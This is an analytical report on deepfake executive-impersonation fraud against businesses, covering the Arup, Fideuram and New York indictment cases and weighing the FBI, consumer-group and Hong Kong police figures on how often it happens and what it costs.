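# How common and costly is deepfake fraud against businesses?

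## The Arup fraud and the voice-clone cases before it

A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. In deepfake fraud against a business, a criminal uses one to impersonate somebody the staff trust, usually a senior executive, and ask for money. The best-known victim is Arup, a London engineering firm. In January 2024 an employee in its Hong Kong office sent HK$200 million, about US$25.6 million, to fraudsters after a video call on which every other participant was fake. Reports of larger losses have followed, such as the alleged thefts in Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million* (2026).

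Arup has some 18,000 staff and, by its own account, had invested substantially in cyber defence, so the size of its loss gave other companies reason to ask whether deepfake fraud was now an ordinary business risk. Different evidence is needed to establish how often the fraud happens, what it costs the companies that fall for it, and whether it is growing or only getting more attention. Arup's loss shows the cost to one company. We can't estimate a rate or a trend from it, even if we add a few more cases that became news because they were striking.

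Many statistics on deepfake fraud mix attempts (any approach by a fraudster) with losses (money actually sent), so it helps to keep the two apart.

### An old fraud with new tools

Executive impersonation fraud, or CEO fraud, means posing as a senior person in a company to make an employee send money or give access. It predates AI. An email with the chief executive's name, a confidential deal and a deadline is often enough, because few finance employees want to delay an acquisition their boss says is urgent. The FBI counts this fraud as business email compromise (BEC), a category in which criminals use hacked or imitated business communications to trick organisations into sending payments. BEC also includes other schemes, such as sending a false invoice from a supplier's hacked account, and by the FBI's count it costs victims billions of dollars a year. None of these schemes requires a deepfake,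 so a large BEC total alone is not evidence of a large deepfake problem.

An employee who distrusts an email can ask to hear or see the sender, but deepfakes threaten that check. If the fraudster can fake both the voice and the face, and controls the call, the check may do harm by replacing healthy suspicion with false confidence.

A voice clone is a synthetic copy of a particular person's voice. The software learns how voices differ from recordings of many people. Given a sample of one person's speech, it can produce new sentences in that voice, either from typed text or by converting another speaker's words. Journal of Accountancy's *How CPAs can combat the rising threat of deepfake fraud* cites OpenAI's March 2024 report that its voice engine could produce speech closely resembling a speaker from 15 seconds of audio. Executives of large firms have far more audio than that online.

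Face-replacement software finds the face in each frame of a video, generates the target's face at the same angle and with the same expression, and blends it into the picture. A simpler method keeps genuine footage of the target and alters the mouth to fit new audio. A fraudster can prepare either kind of fake in advance and play it into a call. Doing it live is harder because the software must finish each frame almost at once and handle unexpected movements by the person on camera. Low resolution and compression can mask the flaws, according to the Journal of Accountancy.

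Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, told an interviewer for the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that after the fraud he had tried to make a real-time deepfake video of himself with open-source software, and that it took about 45 minutes. The result "wasn't particularly convincing", he said, but he was surprised at how far he had got. His test and the 15-second voice sample show that the tools are cheap and that amateurs can use them, but not how many fraudsters do so while an ordinary email still works.

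### What happened at Arup

The public account of the case comes mostly from Hong Kong police, with a few statements from the company. In mid-January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong finance department received a message that appeared to come from Arup's chief financial officer in the United Kingdom. The message was about carrying out a secret transaction, according to the first police briefing, which Kong reported that February in *‘Everyone looked real’*. Chen and Hu (2024), in *Deep sham*, mention social media messages as well as an email.

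The employee had doubts. Up to this point the fraud was the familiar kind, and it was not quite working.

The employee then received an invitation to a group video call. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, describes it most fully, as an "encrypted trading meeting" with four to six other people, some of whom the employee recognised as finance staff from headquarters. After the employee gave a brief self-introduction, the supposed chief financial officer issued investment instructions, told the employee to move money, and abruptly ended the meeting. The fraudsters had posed as busy senior executives, which made the employee reluctant to interrupt.

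The fake colleagues on the call seem to have mattered as much as the fake boss. Police said the worker felt reassured by people who "looked and sounded just like colleagues he recognized", according to a CNN report cited in Dezeen's *Arup victim of multimillion-dollar deepfake video scam in Hong Kong*. Baron Chan, the police officer who briefed reporters, said earlier scams had mostly relied on one-to-one video calls, and a group call full of familiar people was new to his force.

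After the call, the fraudsters went back to text, sending further payment instructions by instant message. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, an average of about HK$13 million each. South China Morning Post's *UK multinational Arup confirmed as victim of HK$200 million deepfake scam* reports that the transfers took place over a week in January. The deepfake served mainly to overcome one person's suspicion, and ordinary messages were then enough to keep the transfers going.

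The fraud came to light when the employee contacted headquarters in Britain. Police received a report on 29 January, according to Hong Kong Free Press, and publicised the case in February without naming the company. Arup identified itself as the victim on 17 May. *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We can confirm that fake voices and images were used."

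Arup's chair wrote in his foreword to the company's *Financial Statement 2024* (2025) that the criminals had used "fake voice, signatures and images". The fake signatures suggest that there was paperwork behind the payments as well as a video call, but Arup has not explained what the criminals signed or who relied on it.

Arup (2024) put the fraud and its associated costs at £25.4 million, or some US$32 million. That is roughly a quarter more than the transfers themselves, which came to about £20 million, the US$25 million reported in headlines. The associated costs presumably include the outside experts Arup hired to investigate, but the accounts give no breakdown. Arup maintained that its financial stability was unaffected, which is fair given its revenue of £2.2 billion, but the effect on profit was substantial. Arup's *Financial Statements and Reports* for the following year show pre-tax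 profit of £43.9 million for the year of the fraud. Without the charge, it would have been about £69 million.

### What is disputed or unknown

The fraudsters had pre-recorded the video conference, according to the police account in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024. It states that there was "no interaction between the informant and the fraudster", and that the fraudsters then ended the meeting "under some pretext" and switched to messaging. Many retellings instead describe a live deepfake, in which criminals disguised with digital faces talked with the employee. ETC Journal (2025), for instance, writes of a "multi-participant, real-time deepfake meeting".

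CPO Magazine's *Hong Kong Video Deepfake Scam Nets HK$200 Million* (2024) gives an intermediate account, in which most of the video was not real-time but the attackers simulated the voices during the call. This may come from a remark Chan made in February. Tech Monitor quotes him as believing that the fraudster "downloaded videos in advance" and then used AI "to add fake voices", which could mean adding them before or during the call. The June reply deserves more weight because it is explicit and came later, after further investigation. The employee's self-introduction does not contradict it, since a recording only has to leave a pause for someone to speak.

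A live group deepfake would show that by January 2024 criminals could run several convincing fakes at once and have them respond to a real person. A recording shows only that they could edit public footage, add cloned voices and play it to someone who would not interrupt. That is much easier to do, but also easier to expose. In the same reply, the government advises people to ask a caller to turn their head, or to test them with questions about the conversation, and a recording would fail either test.

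Police believe the call used recorded video, but no published finding confirms this. Neither the police nor Arup has released footage from the call or named the software used. Hong Kong Free Press reports that Chan pointed to public video and audio on YouTube as the source material, while Construction Management, a trade magazine, reports that the fakes were made from past video conferences. If those were internal meetings, the criminals must have had earlier access to the company or to somebody's recordings. Arup insists that nobody compromised its systems, which fits the YouTube account better.

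Accounts also differ on how long the episode lasted, from a day to a month. The Standard gives two durations in one article, saying that the company lost its money in "just one month" and that the employee made the transfers in a week. Prakash puts a week between first contact and the start of the company's inquiries. The dates point to about two weeks: a message in mid-January, a week of transfers, another week before the call to headquarters in The Standard's version, and a police report on the 29th. A fraud that ran for a week or more looks more like a failure of payment controls than a feat of technology. A second person or a bank had a chance to question each of the 15 transfers. It is not public how all of them went through, which is probably the most useful thing other companies could learn from the case.

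More than one employee may have been deceived, although most accounts describe a single victim. Chan said the fake chief financial officer had also contacted other Hong Kong staff by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video calls, and The Standard reports that they were deceived too. It is not known whether any of them approved a payment.

Police appear to have made no arrests. They had made none by the time Arup came forward in May 2024, and the case was still open when the government replied to the legislator that June. More than a year later, ETC Journal could find no named or sentenced perpetrator. There is also no public sign that Arup recovered any money. Building, another trade magazine, reported from Arup's 2025 accounts that the incident was "resolved", but the relevant note in the accounts shows no recovery and no further charge. According to the note, outside experts carried out a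 detailed independent investigation, after which management was satisfied that the fraud was an isolated incident.

Greig has played down the technology more than most people who cite his company's case. In the World Economic Forum interview, he called the fraud "technology-enhanced social engineering" and doubted that it was a cyberattack in the purest sense, because the criminals persuaded people that the transactions were genuine rather than breaking into anything. He considers such deception as old as recorded history and "deepfake" a glamorous word for someone successfully pretending to be somebody else. The accounts also describe the fraud as a "social engineering led attack".

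Greig is a less reliable source on how common the fraud is. He said in the same interview that his understanding was that this "happens more frequently than a lot of people realize", which became the headline, but he gave no figure. In May 2024 he had told Dezeen that the number and sophistication of attacks had been "rising sharply in recent months". He was referring to invoice fraud, phishing, WhatsApp voice spoofing and deepfakes combined, and to attempted attacks, most of which presumably fail. Dezeen's subheading reported this as a rise in the number of deepfake scams. Greig may well be right that those are rising too, but his statement does not establish it.

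### The 2019 and 2020 voice cases

Other companies had reported losing money to fraudsters imitating an executive before Arup did. Two of those cases are often cited alongside Arup's, and both involved voice alone.

In 2019 a senior executive at a British energy company took a call from someone who sounded like the chief executive of its parent company. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier, and he sent €220,000 (about $243,000), according to GMAL's summary of the case. The case became public through the company's insurer, Euler Hermes. An insurer handling a claim is a good source for the payment and its size, but a weaker one for the use of AI, because it learns about the call mainly from its client. Euler Hermes could report that the executive had recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice, but either a cloned voice or a capable mimic on an ordinary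 phone line would explain that.

The 2020 case was far larger, at $35 million, and retellings have distorted it more. The victim was the Hong Kong branch of a Japanese company, though it is often described as a bank in the United Arab Emirates. The branch manager received a call in what sounded like the director's voice. The caller put him in touch with a lawyer who was part of the fraud, and the manager authorised the transfers. The mistake about the bank probably comes from the title "branch manager". GMAL's own summary places him at a Japanese company in one sentence and calls him a bank manager in the next. The Emirates appear in these accounts because investigators there were tracing the money and asked the United States for help. The case became known through the resulting US court filing.

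A court filing is a more formal source than an insurer's account, and it is strong evidence that investigators took the theft seriously. But its purpose was to trace the money. It states that the fraudsters used voice-cloning technology but includes no technical analysis that an outsider could check. If the sum is right, this fraud took about $9 million more than Arup's, four years earlier and without any video. However, the evidence that AI was involved is weaker than in the Arup case, where the company has confirmed that the voices and images were fake.

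## Cases since Arup: failed attempts and larger losses

In the months after Hong Kong police publicised the Arup fraud, similar attempts at four more companies became public. None has reported losing money. Two much larger cases followed in 2026, one at an Italian private bank and one in a New York indictment that covers victims in several countries.

### Four attempts that failed in 2024

LastPass, which makes a password manager, described a failed attempt in an April 2024 blog post. An employee had received calls, texts and at least one voicemail on WhatsApp, with audio that imitated the chief executive's voice. The employee ignored them and told the security team, because the company didn't normally use WhatsApp for business and the sender pressed for urgent action.

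The attempt on the advertising group WPP was more elaborate. The Guardian reported it in May 2024, citing an email from the chief executive, Mark Read, to colleagues. Fraudsters set up a WhatsApp account with Read's photograph and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with the head of a WPP agency. In the meeting, they posed as Read in the text chat and used a cloned voice and YouTube footage to impersonate another senior executive. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, to try to get money and personal details. Read credited the vigilance of his staff but did not explain how they had detected the fraud.

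That July, a Ferrari executive got WhatsApp messages about a confidential acquisition, apparently from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, but not from his usual number. In a phone call that followed, the voice imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent well, but the executive noticed something slightly mechanical in the intonation. When the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

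That autumn, dozens of employees at Wiz, a cloud security company, received a voice message in which their chief executive, Assaf Rappaport, seemed to ask for their login details. The fraudsters had cloned his voice from a conference talk. Rappaport later told another conference that he is nervous on stage and sounds different there, so employees who heard him every day could tell that the voice was wrong.

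None of the four companies credited detection software. Where an explanation exists, staff relied on what they already knew about the boss or about how the company communicates. A flaw in the clone also helped staff at Ferrari and Wiz. Better cloning software could remove that clue, but it would not have helped the caller name the book.

Four failures in a row don't show that most attempts fail, because a company that stops a deepfake has more reason to publicise it than one that has just lost several million dollars. LastPass and Wiz chose to publicise their cases. Both sell security, so a story about alert staff reflects well on them. WPP confirmed its case after the Guardian obtained Read's email, and the Ferrari story came from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg.

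### Fideuram

The fraud against Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's biggest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, began in February 2026. Corriere della Sera first reported it in September. The details in Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) come from two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

Paolo Molesini, then Fideuram's chairman, received a WhatsApp message that appeared to come from Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, asking for urgent help with an overseas transaction. He then got a phone call from someone who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm and who confirmed the instruction. The callers had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice, according to the sources. Molesini believed the request and told his finance department to arrange a series of transfers, mainly to accounts in China and Hong Kong.

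If this account is right, the fraudsters cloned the lawyer's voice but impersonated the boss only by text message. Executive impersonation fraud normally targets someone junior enough to obey, but here the fraudsters deceived the chairman, who then gave his staff a genuine order. A member of the finance department who rang Molesini to check would have heard him confirm it. Only a call to Messina or the law firm, on a number the fraudsters had not supplied, would have exposed the fraud, and few employees would go over a chairman's head to make one.

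The sources put the theft at €95 million ($108 million), about four times what Arup's employee sent. Fideuram quickly spotted irregularities and alerted banks and authorities in several countries. Authorities in China, Portugal and Italy helped recover about €53 million, but some €36 million is still missing after passing through a chain of foreign accounts and into cryptocurrency. The recovered and missing sums total €89 million, which leaves €6 million unexplained. Some of the money may be frozen but not yet returned, or the figures may come from different dates. Either way, the final loss is well under half of the amount stolen.

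Intesa and Fideuram declined to comment, so neither has confirmed the loss or the use of AI. Molesini resigned in March, citing personal reasons. The sources told Reuters that neither he nor any other Fideuram executive is under investigation. Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national who lives outside Europe for suspected computer fraud.

### The New York indictment

On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment accusing three men, Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, of taking more than $129 million from companies around the world by posing first as chief executives and then as lawyers. (The $190 million in Information Age's headline is almost certainly the same sum in Australian dollars.) The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) calls the technology the men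 allegedly used "super intelligence", while press reports describe it as AI.

The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* (2026). The group looked for employees with authority to move large sums, often in accounting departments. It emailed them in the chief executive's name, asking for help with a confidential transaction. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that the message sometimes came through an electronic signature service such as DocuSign. The group then arranged a phone or video call and used AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and occasionally face.

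The supposed chief executive would then refer the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a large international firm working on the same deal. The fake lawyer gave the order to wire the money. Prosecutors say Soall mostly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script headed "Lawyer Call". It was partly meant to persuade victims not to discuss the matter with colleagues, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*.

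The money allegedly went to accounts in at least nine countries, which Li (2026), in *Three men charged in $130M AI impersonation scheme*, lists, and from there into cryptocurrency. Prosecutors describe six of the victims by industry and location, without naming them:

| Victim | Alleged loss |
|---|---|
| Financial technology company, United Kingdom | $11,578,474 |
| Pet food company, Florida | $5,242,747 |
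| Hospital system, Missouri | $4,829,580 |
| Mutual fund company, Massachusetts | $4,639,918 |
| Hospital system, California | $2,968,497 |
| Bank, Rhode Island | $2,684,580 |

The six losses add up to about $31.9 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), so roughly three quarters of the alleged total has no public breakdown. They average $5.3 million. If the rest were of similar size, there would be around 24 victims in all, which fits the "dozens of companies" in the Hebrew version of Edelson's article (2026). The largest of the six is less than half of Arup's loss. The case is large because the group allegedly repeated the fraud many times, which makes it more worrying for an ordinary company than a single very large theft.

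In October 2024, an employee at a major New York investment firm received a message, apparently from the chief executive, about a deal that required a nondisclosure agreement. The message referred the employee to a fake lawyer, as is usual in these scams. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it. Edelson does not explain what made the department suspicious.

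No court has tested these allegations. Police arrested Soall in Spain in June 2026, Hazan in Spain in August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom in September, and the United States has requested their extradition. Lawyers for Soall and Sheetrit did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and it was not clear whether Hazan had a lawyer, according to the AP report published by ABC News as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026). No plea or extradition ruling appears to have become public since.

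No public report appears to connect this case to the Fideuram fraud, although the alleged method closely resembles the one used there and the Fideuram fraud began in the last month of the period in the indictment. The sums also make an overlap unlikely, because Fideuram's $108 million and the six listed losses would together come to about $140 million, more than the whole alleged total.

### Whether AI made the difference

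Large frauds of this kind happened before anyone could clone a voice cheaply. FACC, an Austrian maker of aircraft parts, disclosed one in January 2016. Someone posing by email as its chief executive, Walter Stephan, had asked an accounts employee for money for a secret acquisition, and the employee sent about €53 million. FACC blocked about €11 million of that and lost the other €42 million, more than the sum still missing at Fideuram. The company dismissed both Stephan and its finance chief.

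The false adviser is not new either. In 2014 Scoular, a grain trading company in Nebraska, lost $17.2 million after its controller received emails in the chief executive's name about a confidential purchase in China. The emails directed him to a contact at KPMG, the accounting firm, for wiring instructions. When he called the number in the email, a man answered to the contact's name. The controller was presumably not expecting a familiar voice, so the man did not need to imitate one. The same may be true of many of the lawyers in the New York case.

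Fraudsters also impersonated executives by phone. Fox News' *Israel says con men stole millions from global companies* describes suspects who called European companies, posed as senior executives and told staff to transfer money. It does not mention AI. It reports that companies worldwide were believed to have lost $1.8 billion to this "Fake-CEO scam" in two years. *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* (2016) covers what seems to be the same case, in which Israel indicted four people over about $10 million taken from five companies. That group allegedly used false email accounts and forged documents, and got almost $6.2 million from one retailer, ICI Paris XL, by impersonating an employee of its supplier Chanel.

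Video impersonation fraud predates deepfakes. From 2015, a French group posed as the defence minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, on Skype calls, using a silicone mask and a mock ministerial office, and took about €55 million from wealthy targets. Fraudsters needed no mask or set in 2025, when they used AI to copy an Italian minister's voice and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million. Reuters says he later got the money back.

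A voice clone therefore helps an old fraud succeed with an employee who doubts the email and wants to hear the boss. FACC's employee paid without that reassurance, so a clone would have added nothing. Arup's employee had doubts, and a fake meeting settled them. How much AI adds to losses depends on how many people, like Arup's employee, would refuse an email but trust a call, and nobody seems to have measured that. The Fideuram case is hard to classify because it is not public whether Molesini hesitated before the lawyer called.

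The rest of the routine still takes human work and criminal connections. Soall's script, for example, was handwritten. Someone also has to find out who can approve a payment, invent a plausible deal, open bank accounts in several countries and move the money on before the victim notices. Prosecutors accuse Hazan and Sheetrit mainly of laundering, and say Hazan boasted of having laundered over $400 million in three years. If the boast is true, he laundered about three times the proceeds of the alleged fraud, which suggests a laundering business that did not depend on deepfakes.

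Cloning may matter more than this. Without AI, a fraudster needs a talent for mimicry or a victim who doesn't know the boss's voice well. With a clone, the same caller can impersonate the head of a hospital system and then the head of a pet food company. That would let one group attack many more companies by phone. ABC News reports that the three defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, but it is not public how many of those received a cloned call, and a group can also send thousands of emails without AI.

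At the New York investment firm, the fraudsters had already deceived the employee, but a department with the power to stop the transfer saved the money. Fideuram's transfers went out, but it recovered more than half of the money, probably because it acted quickly afterwards. Nothing in either account suggests that anyone identified a synthetic voice. A second approver can stop a fraud without doing so, provided that he or she checks the deal independently and doesn't just ask the colleague who was deceived. Even with a better voice clone, fraudsters have to keep the employee away from people who would ask questions, which explains the emphasis on secrecy in cases such as FACC's secret acquisition and the "Lawyer Call" script.

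### How far cases can go as evidence

The cases since Arup show that this fraud can work at a bank as well as an engineering firm, and on a chairman as well as an employee. If prosecutors prove the New York charges, they will also have shown that Arup was not a one-off, because one group could repeat the fraud for more than a year and a half.

The evidence that AI was involved is weaker. In the Fideuram case, it rests on two anonymous sources. The New York prosecutors have not identified the software or explained how the imitation worked, according to Bot Mutiny, although they may do so at trial. Victims and police have no obvious reason to invent a deepfake, but victims have a reason to believe in one, because falling for advanced technology is less embarrassing than falling for a confident stranger on the phone. None of the companies in these cases has published a forensic analysis of a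 recording, and in many cases there may be no recording.

Someone other than the victim made Fideuram's loss public, as happened with Arup and the voice frauds of 2019 and 2020, and the six victims in the New York indictment are still anonymous. There are probably more losses that no insurer, prosecutor or reporter has mentioned. These are likely to be smaller on average, since a theft of $200,000 seldom makes international news. If so, the average loss in the famous cases is higher than the typical loss, and the fraud succeeds more often than the number of those cases suggests.

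Calculating a rate of fraud requires knowing how many companies fraudsters approached or could have approached. The New York case comes closest to providing that number. With thousands of targets and perhaps two dozen victims, the group would have succeeded about once in a hundred tries, or less often. But the number of victims is extrapolated from six losses, and "targeted" may mean anything from one ignored email to a long video call. The rate would also cover only one group, which got caught. Estimating how often companies in general face such fraud requires reports from a much wider set of victims, including those whose losses were too small or too embarrassing to become news.

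## What police, regulators and insurers have counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has the widest set of victim reports. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* is the first to count complaints that mention AI. It lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million. Investment fraud, which mostly hits individuals, made up $632 million of that. Business email compromise (BEC), the category that includes executive impersonation, accounted for 135 of the complaints and $30.3 million of the losses.

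### A small share of BEC

| 2025 | All BEC | AI-related BEC | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Losses | $3,046,598,558 | $30,256,592 | 1.0% |
| Average loss | $123,000 | $224,000 | |

About one BEC complaint in 183 mentioned AI. The average loss in those complaints was much higher than in BEC complaints overall, which could mean that AI helps fraudsters take more money, or that they mainly use it on richer targets. But only 135 complaints mentioned AI, so a single loss of about $14 million would account for the whole difference.

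A complaint counts as AI-related if it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even if nobody has established that the criminals used AI. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* therefore overstates the evidence when it describes the $632 million in investment losses as confirmed AI-assisted fraud.

The AI also doesn't have to be a deepfake. In its notes on BEC, the FBI first mentions chatbots that write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, then voice cloning. An employee who suspects a chatbot wrote a fraudulent email adds one to the count, as does an employee deceived by a fake video call. The published figures don't separate the two, so deepfakes may account for much less than $30 million.

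The breakdown by type of crime is also incomplete. Its 26 categories add up to 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million, leaving out almost 9,000 complaints and $95 million, perhaps because analysts had not settled on a category for them. Some of those complaints may be BEC, but even if all $95 million were losses from BEC, AI-related cases would make up only about 4% of BEC losses.

### What the FBI may be missing

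There are good reasons to think the true number is higher. One is that victims may not know that criminals used AI. The FBI makes this argument about investment fraud, where total losses exceeded $8 billion. It says the gap between that total and the $632 million demonstrates that "many victims do not realize the extent AI may be involved". The gap demonstrates this only if criminals used AI in most of the other cases, which is the point in dispute. Still, victims probably miss a lot of AI, since few people can tell whether a chatbot wrote an email.

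This matters less for deepfakes of executives. Once a company learns that its chief financial officer was never on the video call, there are few explanations other than a fake. A phone call is more ambiguous, because the caller may have been a good mimic. Victims therefore probably fail to recognise many AI-written emails and some voice clones, but few fake video meetings.

Companies such as banks and listed firms may also keep quiet to protect their reputations, and deal with their lawyers and insurers instead. Others report straight to a local FBI office. The FBI warns that its ransomware figures leave out these reports, and the same is probably true of its BEC figures.

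On the other hand, a company that has just wired money to a criminal has a practical reason to tell IC3 quickly, because IC3 has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds. In 2025, the team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake in 3,900 cases. A company missing half a million dollars has a much stronger incentive to report than somebody who has lost $300 to a fake shop.

IC3's figures leave out most foreign victims. IC3 accepts complaints from abroad and received them from more than 200 countries, but these accounted for less than $1.6 billion of the $20.9 billion in total losses, or about 8%. A case like Arup's, which the company reported to police in Hong Kong, might never reach IC3.

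Some deepfake fraud against companies falls outside BEC. The FBI describes job applicants who use fake voices in online interviews, generally to get into a company's network rather than to steal money directly. It counts these cases as employment fraud, which had 691 AI-related complaints and losses of almost $13 million. That category also includes people who lose money to fake employers, so the full $13 million can't be added to the BEC figure.

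The New York indictment suggests that the count could be missing a lot of fraud. Prosecutors allege that one group took $129 million, more than four times the FBI's figure for all AI-related BEC in 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and had victims in several countries.

The five American victims that prosecutors describe allegedly lost $20.4 million between them. If all five losses fell in 2025 and all five companies mentioned AI to IC3, those losses would make up two thirds of the year's total, and the other 130 complaints would average $76,000. That is possible, but it seems more likely that at least some of the five are not in the count.

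The total is also small enough that one more loss the size of Arup's would raise it from $30 million to about $56 million. If the 2026 figure is twice as high, the cause could be a general increase or a single large loss.

### The $6.3 billion estimate

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, gives a much larger figure because it tries to account for unreported crimes. Its report *The Scam Economy* (2026), first published in March, divides the losses reported to IC3 by 14%, the share of fraud victims who go to the police, which multiplies them by about 7.1. In a July update, the group applied this method to the new AI category, raising the total from $893 million to $6.3 billion.

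The estimate covers all AI-related fraud, most of it investment fraud against individuals. Applying the same multiplier to AI-related business email compromise would raise losses from $30 million to about $215 million and complaints from 135 to fewer than a thousand, which is still a small number for a country with millions of companies.

The multiplier also has problems. The 14% comes from a government survey of personal financial fraud against adults (Morgan, 2021, *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*). The survey did not measure how often companies report fraud, and it predates cheap voice cloning. It also measured reports to police, and some people who tell their local police never contact IC3, which would make the multiplier too low.

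A bigger problem is that the calculation uses 14%, a share of victims, as if it were a share of money. Suppose that six people lose $1,000 each, a seventh loses $100,000, and only the seventh reports it. Only one victim in seven, or 14%, has come forward, but the authorities already know about $100,000 of the $106,000 stolen. Multiplying the reported $100,000 by 7.1 would give $710,000. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that victims of larger losses may be more likely to report them, but it uses the 14% because there is no established national estimate of the share of stolen money that is reported.

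The group calls its result a floor, but one survey it cites implies a lower figure. In that 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 26% of people who had lost money to an online scam contacted law enforcement, a rate that would reduce the AI estimate to $3.4 billion. The group also cites Federal Trade Commission research that puts reporting to government agencies at 2.6%, which would raise the estimate to $34 billion. The range is this wide because little is known about how much fraud goes unreported.

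None of these rates corrects for victims who report a fraud without realising that it involved AI. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), the press release for the update, wrongly states that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion". IC3 applies the label "AI-related" to complaints already in its total.

### Whether it is growing

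The FBI did not record AI-related complaints in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier number to compare with the 135. BEC as a whole gives only indirect evidence:

| Year | BEC complaints | BEC losses | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.95 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.77 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |

BEC losses fell by 6% in 2024, the year the Arup case became news, and rose by 10% in 2025. Over the two years they rose by 3.4%, less than inflation. They also grew more slowly in 2025 than losses from the rest of online crime, as total losses reported to IC3 rose by 26%. The average BEC loss fell by a tenth, when it should have risen if deepfakes had made executive impersonation far more lucrative generally.

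That rules out a very large effect on BEC, but AI-related losses could still have grown fast from a low base. If they had tripled from $10 million in 2024 to $30 million in 2025, the extra $20 million would have added less than 1% to the BEC total, too little to notice in the table. The increase in complaints in 2025 doesn't show whether AI-related fraud grew either, because ordinary hacked email accounts could explain all of it.

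### Warnings without numbers

Official warnings about deepfakes are easier to find than counts. The most cited is a 13 November 2024 alert to financial institutions from the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2024), the part of the US Treasury that collects banks' reports of suspicious transactions. FinCEN had seen more reports of suspected deepfakes since 2023, particularly of fake identity documents that criminals use to get past identity checks, according to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN issues alert on deepfakes targeting financial institutions*.

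Opening an account with a computer-generated face on a false passport deceives the bank about who the customer is. Unlike the fraud at Arup, it doesn't require imitating anyone's boss. *FinCEN Warns Financial Institutions of Rising Threat of Deepfake Fraud* (Kennedy, 2024) notes that the alert also mentions BEC. But an increase in reports that are chiefly about identity documents is not evidence that executives are being impersonated more often. Some of the increase may also reflect bank staff learning what to look for.

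The alert could lead to better numbers. American Banker's *Treasury warns banks deepfake fraud is on the rise* reports that FinCEN asked banks to put the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in any suspicious activity report that involves a deepfake, which makes these reports countable. The count would still cover suspected rather than proven frauds, and for the first few years it would partly measure how quickly banks adopted the label.

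The FBI's notices are similar. In December 2024 it warned that criminals were using generative AI for financial fraud. In 2025 it warned twice about messages impersonating senior US officials and helped publish an infographic on deepfake scams. None of the 37 public announcements the FBI lists for that year has a title about deepfakes of company executives. Europol, the European Union's police agency, has also discussed deepfakes in CEO fraud, in assessments of criminal methods and how they may develop.

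Such warnings are good evidence that investigators have seen a method and expect to see more of it. They can't show how common the method is, since an agency that wants people to be careful has every reason to warn early.

### Hong Kong's police figures

Hong Kong has one of the few real counts, because its police have kept separate statistics on deepfake fraud since 2023. By the end of May 2024 they had received reports of three cases, which the Hong Kong Government described to a legislator. One was the fraud against Arup. In another, a gang used face-swapping software and stolen identities to apply for online loans, in a fraud involving HK$200,000.

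The third case resembled Arup's but was smaller. On 20 May 2024 an employee of a multinational trading company got a WhatsApp message from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the head office in Britain. The employee then joined a video conference for nearly 30 minutes, in which the fake officer ordered a transfer of nearly HK$4 million (about US$500,000). Police believe the fraudster altered public videos of the officer and played them in the meeting. The case is far less famous than Arup's and the loss was one fiftieth as large, which fits the suspicion that well-known cases overstate the typical loss.

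Later counts stayed low. Police received three AI deepfake cases from January to November 2024, according to another reply by the Hong Kong Government. Two must be Arup and the trading company, which leaves one new case in the six months after May. From January to May 2026, police recorded none among 11,565 technology crimes, according to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's *Work Related to Safeguarding Information Security* (2026), a government paper for legislators. At the 2024 pace, five months would bring only one or two cases, so having none could easily be chance and doesn't show a decline.

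The public evidence for 2025 is one very large case. The Standard's *HK police upgrade Scameter app with AI engine scam rankings* reports that the biggest single fraud of the first nine months, at HK$145 million, involved a deepfake. The fraudsters imitated an acquaintance of the victim and redirected transfers of virtual assets. The loss was nearly as large as in the Arup fraud, but this case involved no fake executive.

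Deepfake cases are very rare compared with all fraud in Hong Kong, but they are occasionally very expensive. The Anti-Deception Coordination Centre's *Scam Situation in Hong Kong* gives totals that imply about 44,500 deception cases in 2024, with losses of roughly HK$9.2 billion. The Arup case alone accounts for about 2% of those losses.

It also distorted the trend in losses. Lo (2024) reported that online fraud cases in Hong Kong rose by less than 1% in the first five months of 2024, while losses rose by 37%. A police insider attributed the rise in losses partly to two deepfake scams. If those were the Arup and trading company scams, they account for about a third of the HK$590 million increase.

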